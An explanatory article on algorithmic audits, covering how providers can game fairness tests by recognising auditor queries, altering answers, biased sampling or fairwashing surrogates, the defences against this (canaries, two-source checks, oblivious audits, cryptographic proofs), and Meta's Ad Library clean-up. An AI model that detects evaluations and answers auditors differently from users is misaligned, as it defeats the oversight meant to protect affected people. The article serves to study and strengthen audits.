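# The limits of algorithmic audits: gaming, missed emergent behaviour and continuous auditing

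## What an audit of an algorithm does

In an algorithmic audit, an auditor examines an automated system against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. The system may be a scoring formula that ranks loan applicants or a language model with millions of users. The auditor may be an employee of the company that made the system or an outsider, such as a regulator, consulting firm, academic or journalist. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, for example, inspected the ranking algorithm of the hotel-booking site Trivago and found that it favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over hotels with the cheapest rooms.

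Audits exist because the people who build algorithmic systems know far more about them than anyone else. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, describes a series of such gaps. The provider, the company that builds or serves the system, knows more than the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The deployer in turn knows more than the regulator or the person whose application it turns down.

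The word "audit" has no settled meaning. The DRCF uses it for any assessment of an algorithmic system, including a company's review of its own policies. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and reserves the word for a comparison of a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations. The narrower sense is more useful because, as the DRCF itself points out, an auditor without an agreed standard can offer advice but no assurance. For the companies that train the most capable AI models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls for rigorous verification by a third party with deep and secure access to unpublished company information.

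### Who audits, and what they examine

An internal audit is a company's check of its own system. Staff know the code and the data and can correct a fault before release. Outsiders have less reason to rely on the result, partly because companies rarely share it with them, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out. The staff also answer to the managers whose product they are judging. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

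In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outside firm, so part of the same conflict of interest remains. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue was involved in publishing the result, and Raji and colleagues treat the conflicting reports that followed as a sign of how a client can distort a consultant's work.

Outsiders can run an adversarial audit without a contract or the company's consent. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal had 100 bots watch TikTok videos to see what the recommendation algorithm would infer about them. Outside auditors sometimes examine what official testers have left out. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up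 to 100 times more often than white men only after the Gender Shades audit by the campaign group Algorithmic Justice League. Because outside auditors work independently, they have poor access to the systems they audit and sometimes face legal risk for collecting data without permission.

Researchers label these arrangements differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and keeps "third-party" for an auditor the company has not hired, while Raji and colleagues say a firm hired by the company can still be a third party. Knowing who chose and paid the auditor is more informative than the label. Independent audits are also rarer in the research literature than the word "audit" suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing how the parts of an AI system fit together, found that most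 of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and that over 66% were concepts or proposals.

Auditors also differ in what they examine. The DRCF's example is a system that moderates hate speech on a social platform. In a governance audit, the auditor reads the platform's definition of hate speech and its rules for when a person reviews the software's decision. In an empirical audit, the auditor posts harmful, harmless and ambiguous messages from simulated accounts and compares the system's decisions with those the rules require. In a technical audit, the auditor examines the training data, the code and the objective for which engineers optimised the model. An empirical audit can reveal a fault without revealing its cause, so the DRCF suggests it as a first step before a technical audit. For governance audits, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*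 (2025) warns that assurance about committees and decision rights can become disconnected from what the software does.

### From the standard to the report

An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's lending software treats men and women alike first has to decide what counts as the system. It could be the model that scores applications, or the whole process, in which a loan officer can overrule the score. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

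The auditor then needs a standard. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) distinguishes three sources for one, which are technical specifications, law and voluntary codes of ethics. The choice of standard can determine the result of the audit. US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses an auditing tool to show that both claims hold, each under its own definition of fairness.

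Suppose the standard for the bank is demographic parity: the software should approve men and women at about the same rate. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two approval rates. If the software approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, the rates are 0.60 and 0.50 and the gap is 0.10. As a formula,

gap = | P(approval given a man) − P(approval given a woman) |

and the software complies if the gap is no larger than a tolerance fixed in advance. The measure ignores income and credit history, so a gap does not prove discrimination, and a gap of zero does not prove that the software treats each applicant fairly.

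The auditor tests the system on a set of inputs called the audit set. She can use past applications, which reflect real customers but can only be supplied by the bank. Or she can write fictional applications, which gives her control over their contents, though they may not resemble those of any real applicant.

How much an auditor can test depends on her access. With black-box access, she can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model, its training data or its code. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. White-box access lets her see the whole model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the least an auditor should have, because training data or a description of the training procedure is not enough to establish how the finished model behaves;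 the same data can yield very different models. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more. With the weights, auditors can mount stronger attacks and train the model further to see how it then behaves. With "outside-the-box" access to documents and the company's own test results, they can target their tests better. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Cen and Alur concede that black-box evidence does not reveal the developers' intentions or practices.

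The auditor now runs the test and finds the gap of 0.10 among 200 applicants, but she wants to know the gap among all applicants. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.07, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, which is compatible with no difference and with a very large one. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.06 and 0.14.

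Cen and Alur treat this step as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes either compliance or a violation. Auditors can easily leave this choice unstated. An auditor who presumes compliance reports a violation only if the data rule out a gap within the tolerance, while one who presumes a violation passes the bank only if the data rule out a larger gap. With a tolerance of 0.05 and 200 applicants, the data rule out neither, so the bank passes under the first presumption and fails under the second. Presuming compliance also gives a provider a reason to hand over as little data as it can.

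The audit report should make such choices visible. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state one of four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system, mostly through black-box access, and accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. Auditors could rule out deliberate deception on any scale that matters only at the highest level, which Brundage and colleagues judged infeasible in January 2026.

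A customer who hears only that a system "passed its audit" learns none of this. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) uses the term "audit-washing" for cases where a weak audit, or one without a clear standard, gives a company credit for work it has not done. One of its examples is a privacy assessment submitted by Google that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which the company had lost several court rulings over its services. Assessments of that type measure a firm against its own goals. A critical auditor does not fully prevent the problem either. The civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 ended in 2020 with an 89-page report that harshly criticised the company's decisions. Facebook was not required to act on it, however, and its chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors called for. The German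 Marshall Fund paper recommends specifying who audits, what they examine, why and how, so that others can compare the results.

Audit-washing doesn't require a company to interfere with the test. A company that games an audit goes further by improving its result without a matching improvement in what the auditor set out to measure.

### Three assumptions

An auditor who tests a system's outputs uses a finite sample, taken on one date, to infer how the system behaves for its users. This inference is valid only if the system answers the auditor as it answers users, the sample resembles real use, and the system stays the same after the audit.

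Cen and Alur write that people who take part in hiring can hide their preferences from an auditor, whereas black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That claim is too strong, and their own closing remarks list the match between audit evidence and the deployed system as a topic for further work. A provider that recognises an auditor's queries can change its answers to those queries alone. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and cut emissions while they lasted. Even with an honest provider, the results may not match the deployed system if the auditor tests a trial configuration and customers use another. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models, which would catch some of these mismatches.

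The second assumption is difficult to meet because nobody can try every input. For language models, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so results depend on the techniques an evaluator uses. People also use the same model for very different purposes. Vadlamani and colleagues contrast teachers who plan lessons with programmers who write software, and an average over both groups may not describe either one.

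A larger audit set does not fully solve this, because some behaviour appears only in interaction. The DRCF points to algorithms that adapt to how people or other algorithms react, since an auditor cannot reproduce those reactions in an isolated test. Brundage and colleagues observe that a model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but still contribute to harm inside a program that links many of its actions over a long task. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system in use that its designers did not specify and that tests of its parts do not show.

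The third assumption becomes less reliable over time. Developers retrain some models every week or even every day, and the DRCF warns that earlier performance figures may then no longer hold. Other models keep learning on each user's device, so eventually there is no single system to audit. A provider can also keep the same model but change its standing instructions, output filters or available tools. Such changes over time are called drift, and they can happen while the product name stays the same. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions fail. A one-off audit describes the system at a single date, so it provides no way to detect when that happens.

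### Continuous auditing in accounting

Accountants had faced the problem of outdated reports decades earlier. Auditing by hand was slow, so most companies were checked only periodically, often once a year. In 1989 Miklos Vasarhelyi and F. B. Halper developed a system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that measured and analysed the company's billing data as they came in and raised an alarm at anomalies. In continuous auditing, the method that grew from this system, software compares transactions with expected values, tests whether internal controls such as access rights are working, and updates the estimate of where the risks lie. Despite the name, the checks may run hourly, daily or monthly, depending on the business. Badly chosen rules can overwhelm auditors with thousands of false alarms. Tampering is another concern, and one safeguard is a read-only log of the auditors' actions, controlled by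 a third party.

Current proposals for AI borrow the idea of continuous auditing from accounting and combine automated monitoring with deeper periodic reviews. The method suits AI less well because accounting software reads invoices and payments that a business produces anyway, whereas the auditor of a lending model often has to create the evidence by sending queries. A provider that receives such queries every day has more chances to learn to recognise them. Frequent testing can catch a system that has changed since the last test, but on its own it does not expose a system that treats the auditor differently from everyone else, or cover the kinds of use that the audit set left out.

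## A fairness audit the provider can pass by changing a few answers

Suppose a regulator audits the bank's lending software through a query interface. She submits applications from 200 men and 200 women and receives a yes or a no for each. The standard is again demographic parity, and the bank passes if the gap between the approval rates in her sample is at most 0.05. The software approves 120 men (0.60) and 108 women (0.54), so the gap is 0.06 and the bank should fail. Before replying, the bank changes two of the women's refusals to approvals. That raises the women's rate to 0.55 and narrows the gap to 0.05, so the bank passes. The bank hasn't changed its software, which treats women who apply the next day just as it did before.

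Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, derive the general rule. Changing one answer moves the approval rate of a group of n people by 1/n, so each change has the largest effect in the smaller group. To bring a gap of d down to a tolerance of ε, the provider has to change at least

(d − ε) × (size of the smaller group)

answers, rounded up. For the bank that is (0.06 − 0.05) × 200 = 2. A bigger audit set raises the number of changes but not their share. With 4,000 applications the bank would have to change 20 answers, which is still one in 200. An unbalanced set makes cheating cheaper. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, a single changed answer would move their rate by 0.025, more than enough to hide 0.01.

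To do this, the bank has to recognise the regulator's queries and know which applicants are women, and neither is hard. Regulators currently have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), and they often send their queries through an interface that the provider built for auditors. If the applications do not state the applicant's sex, the bank can usually guess it from the first name. Providers have adapted to regulators' queries before, as Meta reportedly did with searches in its Ad Library.

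### Why the auditor cannot see the change

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with only one interface cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The provider knows the questions and the fairness measure. If its honest answers would fail, it looks for another set that would pass. Such a set exists unless every possible set of answers would fail the audit, and nobody would run an audit like that. The provider then sends answers that some compliant system could have given. Asking more questions through the same interface doesn't help, because the provider can change the answers to those too. Repeating a question doesn't help either, because the provider can store its first answer and return it again.

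They demonstrate this on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model gave women the favourable prediction at 0.24 times the rate for men, far below the 0.8 threshold in US employment guidelines. The researchers then simulated a dishonest audit interface that turned some of the women's unfavourable predictions into favourable ones. Once it changed 32% of them, the measured ratio passed 0.8. This is a much cruder fraud than the bank's two answers, but an auditor who saw only that interface would have concluded that the system complied.

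Earlier researchers had shown that a provider can mislead an auditor without falsifying any answers if it chooses the evidence. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, consider a company that publishes some of its decision records as proof of fairness. The crude method is to sort the records into four groups (approved men, refused men, approved women, refused women) and draw the number from each that gives men and women equal approval rates. A careful reader could notice that the ages or postcodes in this sample look wrong. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore fix the number from each group, then choose individual records so that the sample resembles the full data as closely as possible. They measure resemblance by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement that would turn one set of points into the other. In effect, the company leaves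 out a refused woman and includes an approved woman with nearly the same income and address.

Choosing the records this way takes a few seconds for a dataset of a few thousand. Fukuchi and colleagues prove a limit on how well the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, can distinguish the chosen sample from an honest one, even when the detector knows the true distribution of the data. In experiments on synthetic data, the COMPAS records and census data, a detector with her own independent sample also failed to notice the fraud. The proof covers only this test, so others might do better, and it assumes that the data are not too concentrated. An auditor who draws the sample herself from complete records avoids the problem.

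Explanations can mislead in a similar way. When a model is too complex to read, a provider may give the auditor a surrogate, a simple set of rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes how a provider can search for a surrogate that is fairer than the model it supposedly explains. The search often succeeds because many surrogates match the model about equally well but differ in how fair they look. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such a surrogate can also justify later decisions it was not built to explain, and that a surrogate built for one model can work for another. They conclude that detection will be difficult in practice. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes one possible warning sign, a surrogate that matches the model much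 better for one group than for another. Some difference is normal, however, because even a surrogate built in good faith is imperfect. Researchers now also use "fairwashing" for false answers to an auditor's queries, as in the bank's case.

### Planted questions

The simplest defence is to include a few questions whose correct answers the auditor already knows. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the provider changes m of n answers and the auditor has planted k canaries, the probability that she catches at least one change is

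1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary from an ordinary question. With two changes in 400 answers, five canaries and q = 0.8, the auditor catches the bank 2% of the time. Fifty canaries raise this to 18%. By the same formula, a 95% chance would take about 750 canaries, almost twice the number of questions in the audit. Canaries work much better against large frauds. If the bank had to change 40 answers, five canaries would catch it about a third of the time.

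The source of the known answers also matters. Godinot and colleagues suggest that the auditor could pay people to label the canaries or obtain the answers from the provider's public service. Human labels give the right answer, which may differ from an imperfect model's output even when the provider is honest. In the researchers' experiments, the model trained on COMPAS data was right only about two-thirds of the time, so disagreement with a human label would be weak evidence of fraud. The auditor needs to compare against answers from the public service, because they show how the system treats its users.

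### A second source of answers

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues extend this comparison to a larger part of the audit. The auditor sends some questions to the official audit interface and collects corresponding observations from a source the provider does not control, usually the public interface that ordinary users see. Researchers have found discrepancies this way, for example between TikTok's official interface for researchers and its public one during the 2024 European elections. If the two sources should match exactly, a single mismatch reveals manipulation.

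The audit interface and the public page usually do not match so neatly. For hiring software, the interface might have a field for gender, while the public page accepts only a CV. The researchers guess gender from the last letter of the first name, which is right 94.2% of the time for French names. Even an honest provider would therefore produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor raises an alarm only if the count is clearly higher. She must estimate the error rate from an independent source such as a census, because a provider that supplied the figure could overstate it and pass off manipulated answers as bad guesses.

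Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that an auditor who makes 127 comparisons within a budget of 750 queries has a 70% chance of detecting the fraud in their income example. Their formula gives a probability close to 100% for the same inputs, so the 70% is only a rough guide. They also found that comparisons use up queries the auditor needs to measure fairness. With about 340 comparisons, the auditor detected the fraud every time, but the margin of error on the fairness ratio was 57%, far too wide to judge whether the system met the 0.8 threshold.

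The method fails if the provider recognises the auditor on the public interface as well. Auditors can change their network addresses and imitate ordinary users, but this is easier on a social network, where a regulator can read public pages, than with a lender, where she would have to apply for 127 loans.

### Better questions and private knowledge

An auditor can also choose each question based on the previous answers, to leave the provider as little room as possible to change its model's fairness later. Yan and Zhang formalised this in 2022 as manipulation-proof auditing, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines the limits of this approach. In this setting, the provider answers truthfully during the audit but may replace its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, because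 she could ask them again. The auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, such as a linear formula or a decision tree. An audit is manipulation-proof if all models of that type that match the recorded answers have nearly the same fairness gap.

For a simple linear formula, a few well-chosen answers can determine most of the others. A flexible model can give any answer to one applicant regardless of its answers to the rest. For models that can fit any set of answers, the 2024 paper proves that the range of gaps still possible after the audit is

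2 − (share of men asked about + share of women asked about)

where 2 is the widest range possible, since the difference between two rates lies between −1 and 1. If the bank has 10,000 potential applicants, half of them women, then 400 evenly divided questions cover 4% of each group. The remaining range is 1.92. Only the number of questions from each group appears in the formula, so no clever choice of questions can do better than drawing them at random.

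In the experiments, linear models trained on the two larger datasets left little room for manipulation, but tree-based models, which are common for this kind of data, left almost the maximum on two of the three datasets. The researchers conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. Adaptive questions would not have caught the bank in any case, because the method assumes that the provider tells the truth during the audit.

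An auditor can also use her own knowledge of the task. In the 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, she collects a labelled dataset and checks whether the provider's answers agree with it about as well as a competent model's would. If the answers disagree with the labels too often, she suspects the provider of altering its answers. She has to keep the dataset secret. The researchers prove that a provider who knows it can always find answers that look both fair and accurate, as long as such answers exist. Well-known public datasets are therefore poorly suited to this check.

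A provider that doesn't know the dataset can still change as few answers as possible and hope to stay within the auditor's tolerance for error. It can use existing methods for making a model's outputs fairer, and apply them only to the audit answers. The auditor's chance of noticing depends on how unfair her labels are compared with the error she tolerates. If her labels show no gap between the groups, the audit cannot detect this fraud, because changing the answers to look fair also brings them closer to her labels.

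Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the approach on photographs of celebrities and on employment data from Minnesota. Providers could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers raised the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the unfairness a provider could hide fell to zero in one of the four cases they show, a model that detects whether a person is smiling. That task is easy, so competent models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, the provider could still hide some unfairness even with 5,000 questions.

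### Hiding the audit set among other questions

The bank could pass with two changes because it knew which 400 answers counted. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider answers many more questions and never learns which ones the auditor uses.

First, the auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications. Either side may propose the set and ask for changes until it is representative. The provider then runs its model on all 2,000, stores the answers, and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits the provider to those answers without revealing them. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random and retrieves their answers through private information retrieval, which lets her read entries in a database without disclosing which ones. Finally, she computes the gap on those 400 answers and passes or fails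 the provider as usual.

The retrieval step uses a form of encryption that allows calculation on encrypted numbers. Suppose the database holds three answers, 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. She encrypts the list 0, 0, 1 and sends it. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds the results, which gives (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1 in encrypted form. Only the auditor can decrypt it. The provider uses every entry in the same way, so it cannot tell which one she wanted. An additional proof lets her check that the provider used the answers it committed to, so it cannot change them during the audit.

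This adds little computation or traffic. In the smallest test by Godinot and colleagues, with a database of 128 kibibytes, one retrieval took about a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of traffic. Two thousand yes-or-no answers would fill only 250 bytes. The provider's main extra work is running its model on 2,000 applications instead of 400.

The bank now has to make its answers look fair across all 2,000 applications, and by enough that a random sample of 400 will probably pass too. Godinot and colleagues prove that the following number of changes is enough:

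(d − ε + margin) × (size of the smaller group in the candidate set)

The margin allows for random variation in the sample and equals √(2 ln(4/δ) / s), where s is the size of the smaller group among the 400 and δ is the risk of failing that the provider accepts. For a 95% chance of passing with s = 200, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(2 ln 80 / 200), or about 0.21. Hiding 0.01 then takes (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000, or about 220 changes. With five canaries and q = 0.8, the auditor catches the bank about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

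The researchers also ran the calculation for models trained on three real datasets: credit card defaults, the COMPAS records and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. The provider wanted to hide half its gap and have an 80% chance of passing the oblivious audit. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set. The table gives the number of changed answers and the chance of detection with 50 canaries.

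| Data and groups compared | Original gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| Credit, marital status | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Credit, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18.3% | 32.9% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
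| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit's detection rate is often close to double that of the ordinary audit. With only five canaries, its highest detection rate is 20.5%, for race in the COMPAS data. HateDay remains very hard to audit with either method because the original gap is tiny and the smaller language group makes up only 8% of the posts. The provider can remove the gap by changing 26 of the 36,450 answers, and 50 canaries will rarely include one of those 26.

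### How much the hidden audit set adds

These figures overstate how much a cheating provider has to do. The theorem gives a number of changes sufficient to pass with high probability, but fewer may be enough. The paper's appendix tightens the margin, which lowers the 220 changes to 198. A standard normal approximation puts the number needed for a 95% chance of passing at about 80, and the chance of detection at about 15% instead of 37%. That is still an improvement on two changes and a 2% chance of detection.

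The theorem also requires a tolerance at least as large as the margin of 0.21, because otherwise the provider would have to push the gap below zero. The bank's tolerance is 0.05, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Suppose the bank's gap across the candidate set is 0.06, as in the original audit. If it changes no answers, it still passes by chance about 40% of the time. Changing ten answers lowers the candidate gap to 0.05 and raises the chance of passing to about half. Ten changes are one answer in 200, the same share as two in 400, so the auditor still catches the bank only 2% of the time. Removing the gap entirely takes 60 changes and raises detection to 11%, but the bank would still fail about a quarter of the time. An honest bank with no gap would fail just as often, because the uncertainty that makes cheating harder comes from the small sample and affects honest providers too.

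The same problem affects the table. In all seven rows the tolerance is smaller than the margin, so the researchers list the changes needed to remove the whole gap, while a provider facing an ordinary audit only has to hide half of it. Removing twice as much of the gap from a set twice as large takes four times as many changes, or twice the share of all answers, which is why detection roughly doubles. A provider that hid only half its gap across the candidate set would be as likely to be caught as in an ordinary audit, but it would pass only about half the time. For race in the COMPAS data, a normal approximation suggests that about 94 changes would give the desired 80% chance of passing. Detection with 50 canaries would then be about 75%, which is above the ordinary audit's 68% but well short of 90%.

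A more basic weakness is that the digest commits the provider to a list of answers without showing where they came from. The bank could answer all 2,000 applications with a separate, fairer model that no customer uses, and every cryptographic check would still succeed. Only the canaries connect the list to the deployed software, and only if their answers come from the public service. The bank also knows the candidate set, so it can watch for those applications there and treat them as likely canaries. The value of 0.8 for q is an assumption, and doing so could make it much lower.

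Godinot and colleagues call the protocol a proof of concept and acknowledge that a provider can still adjust its answers across the whole candidate set. They suggest drawing equal numbers from each group, which would help with data like HateDay. A stronger alternative would let the auditor run the committed model on encrypted questions, with no shared candidate set, but they consider this too slow and restrictive for most practical use.

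### Proofs about the model itself

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the audited model is the one deployed. They let a provider convince an auditor that a statement about a secret model is true without revealing anything else about the model. The bank first publishes a commitment to its model, which hides the model's contents but prevents the bank from substituting another one later. It then proves that the committed model has a gap of at most 0.05 on a given test set. After the audit, it attaches to each customer's decision a proof that the same model produced it. The bank could no longer change two answers for the regulator, because the altered answers would not have valid proofs.

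Existing systems prove different parts of this chain. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, Confidential-PROFITT lets a provider prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the training data. With ZkAudit, a provider commits to its training data and model weights, proves that the weights resulted from training, and can later answer an auditor's questions about either. *ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a system for bank supervision and tests it on 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022. The system divides them into 32 batches, each with its own proof, and uses a random value to limit the bank's ability to pick convenient records. The resulting demographic parity gap was within 0.0029 of the true value on held-out data. Each proof took under four seconds, so all 32 needed at most about two minutes of computation. The paper also covers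 robustness and drift, but only as a design.

Such proofs require the provider's active cooperation and can take a lot of computation, especially for large models or for proofs of training. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note in their paper on two-source audits that current regulation does not support such proofs. An auditor could impose the other defences with far less change to the provider's systems.

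A valid proof can also give a misleading picture of the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a provider that knows the test data in advance can construct training data to match. The provider trains a model honestly on that data, commits to it and uses the same model for customers, so every proof is correct. In one experiment, the model scored over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the attack. The researchers examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, some because their designers had tests on public datasets in mind. They did not break the cryptography in any of the nine.

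The remedy is to make the provider commit to its model before it sees the test data, and to draw those data independently of the model and its training set. Luck and colleagues doubt that any secure audit can rely on public test data or reuse a test set that the provider has largely seen. Their warning applies to the oblivious protocol too, because the provider sees all 2,000 candidates before it answers. Even if the candidate set is representative, a model can behave well on those applications and badly on similar new ones. Two of the three schemes that resisted the attack keep checking the model during deployment, when new data arrive anyway.

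Secure hardware can also tie an audit to a particular model, usually with less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the operating system cannot read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what such an environment has loaded. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code and settings, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider includes a fresh random number in the request, so the provider cannot reuse an old report.

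*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI models. The provider loads its model into the secure environment, the auditor loads her test code and data, and neither has to show the other what they loaded. The environment runs the test and signs the result for a public registry, where users can check that they are dealing with the model that passed. A prototype ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1 model. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the provider has to run its service on suitable machines.

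The signed report shows which program ran and what result it produced. It would still be valid if the provider had seen the test set beforehand, or if the test set did not resemble the bank's customers. It also does not protect an applicant whose bank sends her application to a different model, unless she or someone acting for her checks the signature on her decision.

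## Meta's Ad Library and the 2020 Facebook election study

The example of the bank that changes two answers is hypothetical, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced a real test of this kind when Japanese regulators searched its public ad database for scams. Meta deleted the scam ads that such searches would find, and it and its critics disagree about whether that was gaming the test.

Meta opened the Ad Library in 2018, two years after fake political ads spread on Facebook during a US presidential election. Anyone can search this database by keyword for ads on the company's platforms. On 31 December 2025, Reuters reported in *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* how Meta had managed those searches, drawing on internal documents from several departments, including finance, legal, public policy and safety.

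### How Meta cleaned up the search results

In 2024, Japanese regulators were dealing with large numbers of ads for fraudulent investments and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. They searched the Ad Library to see how many scams came up, which Meta staff described as a "simple test" of the company's performance. Meta feared that a poor result would lead Japan to make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff estimated that verification would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of revenue. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be nearly $8 billion.

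Meta began a broad crackdown on scam ads in Japan. Its staff also worked on what they called the "prevalence perception" of scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the Ad Library. They then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days of the effort.

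A prominent legislator from Japan's ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Meta staff cited the interview as a sign that the government had noticed. Japan did not mandate the verification that Meta feared, though Reuters does not establish that the cleaner search results were the reason. The responsible ministry declined to comment.

Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" that it has used in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff compiled keyword lists for individual countries to imitate the searches regulators might make. Much of the rest of the playbook is meant to delay regulation. A year before it expects new rules, Meta offers voluntary verification and asks for time to let it work. Six months later it verifies only "new and risky" advertisers, and if the government still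 makes verification compulsory, it asks for an extension.

Meta also changed the library so that searches now show only active ads by default, which leaves out scams the company has already blocked. When a search returns an ad, Meta's systems run their enforcement checks on it again. Managers proposed removing keyword search, but Meta kept it because it expected regulators to object.

### Enforcement or gaming

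Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that these removals were not misleading. He said the company deletes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year and that verification works best alongside other measures.

His point about the deletions is strong, because a scam ad that Meta has deleted can no longer defraud anyone, whereas the bank that changes two answers for the regulator still refuses the same women the next day. An auditor who compared the library with what users see, as in the two-source audits described earlier, would find no discrepancy, because the ad is gone from both.

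Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator who left in 2023, called the practice "regulatory theater". Godinot and colleagues also treat it as manipulation and write that Meta deleted the ads found by regulators' searches instead of filtering scams systematically. Their claim goes further than Reuters, which reported that Meta ran a broader crackdown at the same time. The keywords also came from Japanese users of the library in general, so Meta was inferring what regulators would see.

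Stone and his critics can both be right about the facts. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in Japan, and the popular search terms return 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the number of scam ads on the platform falls by only 5%, but the regulators' searches no longer return any. There are fewer scams, but a regulator who relies on the searches will think the problem has almost disappeared. If Meta instead removed half of all scam ads regardless of search terms, the searches would return about 250, and the fall would match the improvement for users.

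A regulator could tell these situations apart by comparing scam rates for popular search terms with those for rarely searched ones, before and after the crackdown. A similar fall in both would support Meta's account, while a large fall only for the popular terms would suggest gaming. She should record the results the first time she searches each term, because Meta rechecks the ads that a search returns. A random sample from a complete copy of the library would be better, since Meta would not know which ads she was examining. Police reports of fraud would provide a check that does not depend on the library.

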